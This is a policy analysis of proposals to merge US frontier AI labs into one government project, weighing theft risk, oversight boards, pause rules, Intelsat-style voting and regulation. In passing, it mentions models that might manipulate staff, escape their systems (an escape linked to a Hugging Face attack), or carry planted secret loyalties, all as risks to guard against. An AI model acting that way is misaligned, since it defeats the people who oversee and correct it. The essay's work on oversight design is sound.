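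Suppose, using invented numbers, that three labs each have a 10 percent chance of theft per year, that this chance doubles during a one-year handover, and that the finished project then has a 10 percent chance per year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft during the handover year is 49 percent, compared with 27 percent if the labs stay separate.

| Time since the start | Chance of a theft so far, with a merger | Chance of a theft so far, with separate labs |
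|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% | 27% |
| 2 years | 54% | 47% |
| 3 years | 59% | 61% |

On these numbers, the merger makes theft more likely for over two and a half years, even though the finished project is much safer than three labs. If the most dangerous models arrived during that time, the merger would have made theft more likely just when it could do the most harm. The project could reduce this risk by keeping the networks separate until all of them met the same standard, and by leaving old weights where they were.

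A merger in a crisis would make most of these problems worse. Managers would skip vetting or leave it until after people had access, and they would choose leaders before anyone had agreed on a plan. Yet a forced merger would most likely begin in a crisis. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push Washington toward direct control: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a big advance that regulators learn about too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. Most of these could happen suddenly.

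A crisis could make a merger easier in some ways. Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, and researchers who would normally resist a merger might volunteer in an emergency, as many physicists did in the Second World War. The railroad takeover took only days and worked tolerably well, partly because the same crews kept running the same trains. A government that thinks it may need a merger should therefore pass the law, vet the key staff and prepare the buildings in advance, even if it hopes never to use them.

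### Signs that a transition is failing

Officials could easily watch the wrong things. They can count completed audits and signed agreements, but jhallard argues that research speed and the knowledge in people's heads are much harder for a government to see. A few measures would help, provided someone records them at each lab before the merger.

- **Departures of key people.** Total turnover says little. Each lab should list the people it couldn't train its next model without, and three or four losses from that list in a month would be a serious warning.
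- **Slower routine work.** If a small update that used to take three weeks takes six, the hidden slowdown has probably begun, whatever the staff say in surveys.
- **Slipping training runs.** One late run proves little, because large runs are often late. Repeated delays with a different explanation each time suggest that nobody is in charge of the research plan.
- **Exceptions to security rules.** Some will be unavoidable during the move. The number still open after 30 days should fall every month, and if it rises, the project is buying speed with the security that was supposed to justify it.

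## Building checks into a single project

If a merger goes ahead anyway, the project's founders still have to decide what it may do without anyone else's permission. They can put overseers inside it, narrow its job, divide control of it among several governments, or do all three.

### Seven safety features

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and proposes seven features to make a catastrophe less likely. She takes no position on whether a merger is wise. The features are channels for reporting danger, rules for pausing, a board with binding authority, separate auditors and risk monitors, a unit for foreign intelligence and crisis planning, research on verifying treaties, and a plan for letting AI do the project's research.

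The board matters most, because the other features mainly produce warnings that somebody has to act on. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a large model at a new level of compute and the use of a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. Members would have the same access to data centers and staff as the contractors who work there. Decisions that are hard to reverse, such as resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority. The board is there to stop a director who wants to go ahead despite warnings. It would judge only technical safety, not diplomacy or strategy, so that it didn't become too powerful.

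Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's pause rules to define the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as guiding an amateur through the whole process of making and using a bioweapon. The developers would also need the board's approval before and after pre-training, before any internal use of the model, and before giving it each new permission, such as internet access. Each time, they would present a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. Nuclear regulators already work this way, requiring a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

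In an emergency, any employee could stop a training run by asking one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee would have perhaps an hour to justify the stop, and more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. An employee could abuse this power to sabotage the project, but only briefly. Toyota gives its assembly workers a similar power to halt the production line.

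A single project could keep its thresholds without worrying about a less careful American rival, the problem Anthropic faced when it dropped its promise to pause. But it would still have to worry about China. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a strict board might stop the project for years. Officials who had promised Congress a lead over China would be tempted to accept a weaker argument, or to raise a threshold just before a model reached it.

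The dissent channel addresses a different failure, in which junior researchers see a problem and their managers don't want to hear about it. At some government agencies, managers only have to receive such complaints. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process, in which a panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, has to resolve the dispute. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having a representative argue the case.

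Whistleblowers would find it hard to stay anonymous in a secret project if only six people knew about the experiment they reported. Existing law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is difficult to prove for a disaster that has never happened. Hastings-Woodhouse would extend the protection to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. But agencies have sometimes punished dissenters even when their own rules forbade it. There will also be fewer people to report problems as AI takes over the research.

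The risk monitors would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint but would have no say in whether to proceed. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the estimate from the decision because people who want to train a model may talk themselves into a low estimate. A 1983 National Research Council report also recommended keeping the two tasks distinct, but it did not recommend separate staff because they might stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes justify separate staff here, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them in contact. The larger weakness is that experts disagree enormously about these probabilities. A director who disliked an estimate of 10 percent could easily find a qualified forecaster who would say 1 percent. Separate auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its own rules, but presidents can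 dismiss inspectors general as well.

The other three features would be easier to neglect without anyone noticing.

- The intelligence unit would be separate from the developers, so that they couldn't exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster. Its own chiefs could still tell the president what he wanted to hear.
- The verification researchers would look for ways to check that other countries were obeying a treaty, for example with controls built into chips. If their budget disappeared, nobody would miss their work until a treaty was close.
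- The automation plan would cap how much AI could speed up the project's research. If research went 30 times as fast, people might need 30 times as many hours to supervise it, and a project in a hurry could redefine "supervise" instead.

### What happened to the model for the board

Hastings-Woodhouse would prefer to model the AI board on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at American nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Energy Department must respond to the nuclear board's recommendations but doesn't have to accept them, so she would give the AI board more power.

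Since she wrote, the nuclear board has shown how an overseer can fail without being abolished. Its acting chairman's term ended on October 18, 2025, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) announced that it would remain below its quorum. GAO had warned that the board could fall to one member and lose the ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings. After a year without three members, it could offer little more than nonbinding advice, according to The Spokesman-Review. Lee (2026) signed an April letter, *FY26 Shutdown Impact and Lessons Learned*, alone as "Board Member", which suggests that the empty seats had not been filled.

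A president can also dismiss board members now. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress can't stop presidents from dismissing Federal Trade Commission members without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) says the ruling lets presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve the same day, but nobody should assume that a new AI board would get one.

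Requiring a fixed number of votes could limit the damage from dismissals. Suppose a five-member board needs a two-thirds majority, or four votes, to approve a training run. If three members vote for the run and two object, it fails. If the president then dismisses the two objectors and the rule counts only sitting members, the run passes 3–0. If the rule requires four votes however many seats are empty, the run cannot pass until the Senate confirms a replacement. Vacancies on an AI board should stop the work, rather than silence the overseers while the work goes on, as they did on the nuclear board.

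Even then, a patient president with a friendly Senate could fill the board with people who approve everything. Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a plan in case a group inside the project attempts a coup, but otherwise sets aside the wider danger of concentrated power. The features she proposes would do more to prevent an accident than to restrain a government that wanted to misuse the project.

### A project that only pre-trains

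In the discussion of Forethought's 2024 article, Davidson says he would limit what the project can do, as well as have outsiders monitor it closely. The project would only pre-train models, test them for catastrophic risks, and do whatever further training those tasks require. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products and sell access.

This would remove several harms. The project couldn't charge customers monopoly prices or steer the products toward its own interests, and it would have no large profits to spend on lobbying or buying newspapers. Several companies would compete for the public's business. Western labs would also stop racing to do larger pre-training runs, although the companies could still race in the later stages of training.

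The project would still have the best model before anyone else. Forethought suggests making it share models near the frontier, but the arrangement depends on how near they are. The project's private advantage would be small if the companies' models were one month behind, but if they were a year behind, its staff would have a model that nobody outside could match. The project could widen the gap without breaking any rule by testing each model for longer before handing it over.

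The single project could also use AI to speed up its own work. Davidson's list of permitted tasks includes training AI agents for AI research, which is the ability most likely to give one organization a runaway lead. And if someone planted a secret loyalty during pre-training, every company's products might inherit it. But the companies' experts could examine the weights, so they would be more likely to discover it than if the project shared nothing.

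However, sharing the weights would weaken the security case for a merger. Suppose six companies and the project each have a 10 percent chance of a theft per year, as in the earlier example, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 52 percent, compared with 34 percent for four separate labs. The companies could avoid the added risk by adapting the models on the project's own secure computers. But then the project could cut them off at any time, which would make them a much weaker check on it.

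### The original Intelsat

Davidson's design still leaves one government in charge. Some designs, including Belfield's and Brundage's, bring in other governments. The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes the most detailed voting rules, based on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat's history. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed a temporary agreement. Members put in money and received satellite service, a share of the returns and access to the technology. COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, managed the system and hired other companies to build it.

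Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the network. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing could pass without it. But important decisions also needed 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so the Americans had to win over some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

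Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to move management away from COMSAT. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Its history shows that the United States will sometimes share control of a valuable technology that it could have developed alone. But no member could use a telephone satellite to overpower the others, so Intelsat doesn't show what happens when a technology makes that possible.

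### Intelsat for AGI

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill proposes nine founding countries. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to chipmaking. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but wouldn't be a founder, because MacAskill hopes China will join later.

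The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would ban frontier training outside it. The draft treaty initially limits outside training runs to 10²⁷ operations, two and a half times Berg and Ho's estimate for Grok 3. Countries that didn't join but obeyed the limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the limit would lose all trade in AI.

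The United States would run the project from day to day, and the other governments would have influence over only a few large decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that this makes the plan more feasible and less bureaucratic. Three physical or technical measures are meant to keep the United States from simply taking over:

- Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.
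- The leaders of every founding country would have access to *kill switches* that shut the data centers down.
- The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and decrypting them would take the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

MacAskill calls the proposal a tentative best guess and has become more hesitant about international projects since he first wrote it. He also suspects the US government would reject the kill switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

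### Working out the votes

The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the eight other founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries that obey the rules, and new members could buy the remaining 23 percent. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI and when to release a model, need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The United States therefore needs five other founders to agree, and any four founders can block a decision. The other countries can't pass anything without the United States, because together they hold at most 48 percent of the votes.

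How hard the first requirement is to meet depends on the nonvoting shares. Companies can buy part of the 23 percent but can't vote. The plan doesn't make clear whether the 10 percent carries votes. It probably doesn't, because the draft treaty offers influence only to members. The plan also doesn't say whether nonvoting shares count toward the total. The table assumes the eight allies split their 15 percent equally, giving each just under 1.9 percent.

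| Which shares count toward the total | Shares needed for two-thirds | What the United States needs besides its 52 |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, and all of them vote | 66.7 | Five founders and another 5.3 from anyone |
| 90, if countries buy all of the 23 and the 10 has no votes | 60 | Five founders |
| 67, if only the founders vote and other shares don't count | 44.7 | Five founders, and only because of the founders' rule |
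| All 100, but only the founders vote | 66.7 | All eight founders |

In the third case, the United States has 78 percent of the votes that count, so it meets the two-thirds requirement alone. It would still do so if voting countries outside the founding group held up to 11 percent of the shares. In the last case, any one ally could block a major decision, because the nine founders together have only a third of a percentage point more than they need.

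The founders' rule is therefore the only dependable limit on the United States, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. If companies bought most of the 23 percent and their shares didn't count, the United States could choose the AI's values, release its weights and amend the treaty without any ally's support. Enforcing the treaty is also a major decision, so the United States could block action against itself however the votes are counted. The drafters could fix both problems in two sentences, by restoring the founders' rule and barring a country from voting on its own violations.

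The draft is also temporary, and the members would negotiate a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. The satellite allies accepted weak terms in 1964 partly because they expected, correctly, to be in a stronger position later. But after AGI, the country that controlled most of the project might not need to bargain.

### Once the project is powerful

Forethought asks what would stop a merged project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power. Its checks would be only a matter of policy, and no competitor would gain if it dropped them. The answer depends on whether a check is a rule that the people in charge of the project could change or something that others physically control.

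| Check | What it rests on | How a determined US government could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | A law | Dismiss the members who object |
| Pause thresholds, risk monitors, dissent panels | Laws and project rules | Loosen the rules or reassign the staff |
| Limiting the project to pre-training | A law | Call new activities "testing" |
| Allied votes | A treaty | Block enforcement or withdraw |
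| Near-frontier weights in companies' hands | Possession by others | Stop sharing newer models |
| Divided weights | Technical control by others | Keep a decrypted copy |
| Kill switches | Technical control by others | Disable those on American soil |
| Data centers in allied countries | Possession by others | Train on the American half |

The rules are still useful because dismissing a board member or leaving a treaty is a public act that warns Congress, the courts, staff and allies while they can still respond. But once a government has an AI that can replace most of the people it depends on, a warning may come too late.

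The physical and technical checks hold longer, though all of them have gaps. Dividing the weights protects a stored model well, because a thief or a disloyal government would need the cooperation of six founders. But chips have to decrypt a model to run it, so once six founders approved its use in an American data center, a working copy would exist there. The kill switches conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the data centers cut off from outside networks, which rules out a remote switch, and in her plan even the president would have to give the order through someone on site. Allied governments would therefore need their own people in the building, and American soldiers could remove them.

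If half the compute were abroad, defecting would set the United States back by only six to nine months of compute growth, at the growth rates used earlier. Each of the eight allies would have, on average, a sixteenth of the total, so they could compete only by combining their chips quickly. The Netherlands could stop supplying chipmaking machines, but the chips already in American data centers would keep working.

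None of these checks would reliably restrain a US government that already controlled a superintelligence. They can make it harder for the government to reach that point unnoticed, and they might give allies a few months to act. The checks are worth having if the allies get their switches and data centers before the first dangerous training run.

### Conditions to demand before approval

An adviser who can't stop a merger could still make approval depend on the following conditions.

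1. Training needs the votes of a fixed number of board members, and an empty seat never counts as a yes.
2. Allied governments or other outsiders appoint enough of the board to block a decision, so that the president can't dismiss every objector. Lawyers should confirm beforehand that US courts would accept this.
3. The project sets its pause thresholds before its first training run. Loosening one takes a supermajority of the board and 90 days' notice to Congress.
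4. Risk estimates and dissent findings go to Congress and the allied governments on the day that the director receives them.
5. The law states how many months the models available to outside companies may lag behind the project's best internal model, and independent testers measure the gap.
6. Major decisions need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, the treaty says how nonvoting shares count, and no country votes on its own violations.
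7. Allied data centers, divided weights and shutdown controls are working before frontier training begins, and every founder has shut down a real training run in a drill.

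## Getting the same gains while keeping several labs

Most of those conditions could also apply to separate labs, and a government can impose them without owning any chips. So the case for a merger should count only the gains it would add to the best arrangement that keeps the labs separate.

### Control without ownership

Two researchers coined the term *soft nationalization* in 2024 to describe what they considered a more realistic prospect than a new Manhattan Project. They expected the US government to tighten its control over the labs step by step as security worries grew, and to take them over only as a last resort. They listed 13 sets of policy levers in four groups, with mild and severe versions of each.

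| Group | A mild lever | A severe lever |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Permanent government liaisons at each lab | Officials appoint the executives |
| Operations | Labs report large training runs | The government bans them |
| Security | Outside tests of a lab's defenses | Clearances for key staff, classified research |
| Finance | A minority stake | A full buyout |

Their main claim was that some combination of these levers would satisfy American security concerns in nearly every scenario. This is plausible for theft of model weights, since a government can help three companies with vetting and counterintelligence as well as it can help one.

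The claim is less convincing for a crisis. It relies partly on the obstacles to a takeover, such as the labs' enormous value and the American preference for private competition. A government that seriously feared superintelligence might find the money and pass the laws anyway. The two researchers also predicted that Washington wouldn't slow AI down without an agreement that included China. If they were right, soft nationalization would help protect the weights but do little about the race.

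### The levers Washington has pulled

| Lever | What happened in 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | A June order set up a 30-day procedure | Voluntary |
| Limits on customers | Anthropic had to bar foreign nationals from two models | Binding, but lifted after 18 days |
| Contracts | The Pentagon dropped Claude and labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Binding, partly blocked in court |
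| Compute | Chinese companies need licenses to use large numbers of advanced American chips abroad | Binding |
| Internal controls and audits | Six companies signed the White House Accord | Voluntary |
| Ownership | President Trump showed interest in stakes in the labs | Only talk |

The binding measures determine who may use a model or a chip, but none sets a standard for guarding weights or a limit on how fast a lab may train models.

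The June order (Executive Office of the President, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*) also provides for classified benchmarking of models. The review framework was confidential, and in September advocacy groups asked the president to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The secrecy matters because the administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and outsiders couldn't tell whether it reviewed every lab's models in the same way.

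Government stakes would go further, but it isn't clear what they would achieve. At the old valuations, which totaled $880 billion for Anthropic and OpenAI, 10 percent of each would cost $88 billion and give the government only some influence. A *golden share* could cost much less and would carry a veto over certain major decisions, such as the sale of a lab or perhaps a dangerous release. Neither kind of share would make weights harder to steal. Stakes in all the labs might reduce competition between them, since the government would gain little when one took customers from another, but they would also give the Treasury a financial reason to dislike delays.

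### The Accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The table gives the deadlines reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

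| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

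All of this is still voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different sets of standards. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would help prevent escapes like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it would not stop a spy from copying the weights.

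The Accord doesn't limit the pace of development either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amazon, whose best model was about half a year behind the leaders, hasn't signed. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

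The labs do face some binding rules. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The Accord could also make later regulation easier, because an auditor who already knows a lab's systems could start work for a regulator sooner.

### The bills before Congress

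*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would go much further, though none is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing system and let the government block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in force.

| Proposal | Status in early December | Who would test models | Standards | Limit on pace |
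|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the labs | Set by the government | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Announced by Senator Adam Schiff on December 3 | Independent organizations | Approval required before release | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version of a July bill | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | No |

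The SAFE AI Act comes closest to providing the gains expected from a merger. Evaluators would test models both before a lab used them internally and before it released them. Under the MONITOR Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a lab needs approval only to release a model, so it could presumably still race to build a better one for its own research. The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

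The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would address part of the race problem, because a lab that cuts its testing would have to pay for more of the harm it causes. Liability would work best for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. No company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth, so liability can't replace a limit on pace.

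The bills look less useful against theft because the rules Hashim and colleagues describe cover testing, release and pace, but don't set a required level of protection for model weights. A bill to replace a merger's security benefits should set deadlines for every frontier lab to reach SL4 and then SL5, with government help where companies can't manage alone.

The other difficulty is that most of the SAFE AI Act wouldn't apply for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the act became law in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028. That is late, but a merger would probably take even longer.

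Legislation is also unlikely to pass quickly. Congressional committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The administration also prefers working with the companies to regulating them, as Vice President JD Vance made clear at the Accord's launch (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

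Lawmakers' ambitions have risen quickly, however. In June, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, Trahan had revised the bill to keep stronger state laws in place.

The companies are trying to shape the legislation. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act, and might even make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. The next month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation with embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He said Anthropic had voluntarily begun working with such evaluators.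 An adviser should judge Anthropic's position by the text it supports in Congress, since the essay commits it to much less.

### Slowing three labs without owning them

In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offer four practical options for limiting pace. They worked these out in about a week and call them tentative.

1. **A temporary pause.** For example, labs would have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
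2. **Minimum shares of compute.** Labs might have to spend 70 percent on serving customers and 25 percent on safety research. Auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety, because labs would publish nearly all the code and results from that 25 percent.
3. **Older models for research.** A lab could automate its AI research only with models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier.
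4. **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors would estimate each lab's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the lab would have to keep it below 1 percent a month, for example.

The second option would leave 5 percent of compute for everything else, including training better models. Gan's model starts with labs spending half of their compute on capability research, so this would be a tenfold cut. The limit would apply to every lab at once, which is the main way a merger would reduce racing. Lifland and his co-authors think the government could impose some form of pacing today with little preparation. They add that pacing would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal.

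They prefer the risk limit if a government can run it well, but in the example the total risk grows with the number of labs. One lab that used its full 1 percent every month would have an 11 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. If three labs did so independently, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 30 percent. A merged project under the same limit would therefore be much safer, unless the regulator set one limit for the whole industry and divided it among the labs.

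### Plan A and its critics

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind those proposals, had already published a more ambitious plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. It describes a scenario that the group recommends rather than predicts. The United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Several companies in several countries stay at similar levels of capability, and the public can see their research.

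Several labs doing open research would be almost the reverse of a secret single project. If several companies in different countries have similar capabilities, none has a private lead it could use to dominate the others. Open research lets outsiders check whether a company's safety case is sound. It would also leave spies fewer ideas to steal, though the labs would still have to guard their model weights.

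Plan A's openness drew the longest objection in the online discussion. One critic feared that researchers would discover and publish a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centers useless. He wanted only researchers with security clearances to share advanced work, with Chinese officials present in American labs and Americans in Chinese ones. Another reader pointed out that both governments would then know about any such method and could use it secretly. A Plan A co-author replied that restricting researchers' speech would probably make the public worse at judging risks. Plan A tries to slow progress in methods as well as limit data centers, and another commenter estimated that about 90 percent of such progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that is right, a small lab is unlikely to make the discovery the critic fears.

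Other critics thought Plan A allowed too little time. One preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily and let research continue, which he thought could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Plan A includes a longer delay, called Plan S, as an alternative and says it might be better than the plan it recommends.

For someone judging a merger now, the bigger problem is that Plan A depends on China. Amodei welcomes White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline is a much smaller step than verified limits on training. A merger might simplify verification, because Chinese inspectors would have only one American organization to watch. But the merged project would have to admit those inspectors, which is hard to imagine if it was built to keep Chinese intelligence out. Domestic rules are a more natural first step, since the two governments could later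 agree to apply the same limits.

### Two rivals and a dangerous discovery

Anthropic and OpenAI, two competing labs, had to handle a dangerous discovery together with the US government in December 2026. On December 5 the labs published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the government before the public, named no algorithms, withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings. Both also brought forward their own move to newer encryption standards to the first half of 2027.

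By then the National Security Agency had already urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards, as Hashim and colleagues report. On December 3 the Accord's signers and the task force discussed the government's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post. Keeping the methods out of the first public announcement required neither a merger of the labs nor a new law.

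This is useful evidence that rivals can be trusted with a dangerous result. But the labs gave up little by keeping quiet, since neither had to delay a product or let the other get ahead. Both also depend on the cryptography in question. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had also asked them to pause their cryptography research. They announced no pause in their statement, so the case doesn't show that voluntary coordination can stop work that a lab wants to continue.

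It also doesn't show that the secret will last. Two labs found weaknesses independently, so a third may well do the same, and it might be in a country that doesn't tell the US government first. A merger would reduce the number of Western labs that could leak such a finding, but it couldn't stop a Chinese lab from discovering the same thing.

### Merger, regulation or the present arrangements

The table assumes a merger that bans frontier training outside the project. The middle column assumes a law at least as strong as the SAFE AI Act, with security requirements added.

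| | Merger | Regulated labs | Present arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Fewer targets eventually, but more danger during the handover | Several targets, with the weakest lab brought up to standard | Several targets, at or just below SL3 by outside estimates |
| Racing | Ends between Western labs, may worsen with China | Slows if the law limits pace | Continues |
| Standards | One set, which the project's owner enforces on itself | One set, which an outside regulator enforces | Voluntary controls and a few state laws |
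| Error correction | Internal teams and appointed overseers | Rival labs and evaluators with full access | Rival labs and outsiders with limited access |
| Power | Most concentrated | Divided among labs, with a strong regulator | Divided among labs, with few public checks |
| Transition cost | Three to nine months of lost progress, and up to $880 billion or more to buy two labs | A new agency and about 18 months before most rules apply | None |

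Keeping several regulated labs would make errors easier to correct, concentrate less power and cause less disruption than a merger. Regulation could also limit racing about as well as a merger, if the law actually limits the pace of development. A merger might still protect better against theft once the handover is over.

Supporters of a merger can object that the option in the middle column doesn't exist. Congress has passed none of these bills, the companies are lobbying over the details, and the Accord leaves them to write their own standards. If good regulation is unlikely, the merger should be compared with the right-hand column, where the race continues. Someone who expects that race to end in disaster could reasonably accept a good deal of concentrated power to stop it.

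But a merger would depend on the same government that would otherwise regulate the labs. A Congress that can't agree to limit how fast three labs develop AI would have to ban training outside the project and compensate the labs' owners. A president who would appoint a weak regulator would probably appoint a weak director too, and after a merger there would be no other Western lab to expose the director's mistakes. A fair comparison should therefore assume equally competent government in both cases.

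The objection still has some force if the government is well-meaning but poorly informed. A director can order his own staff to show him a training run, while a regulator may face company lawyers and selective reports. Embedded evaluators would close much of that gap. Lifland and his co-authors warn that their risk limit would hold up less well under an incompetent or malicious government, because risk estimates are so subjective. A government that doubts its own skill could also start with rules that are much easier to check, such as ones based on counting chips.
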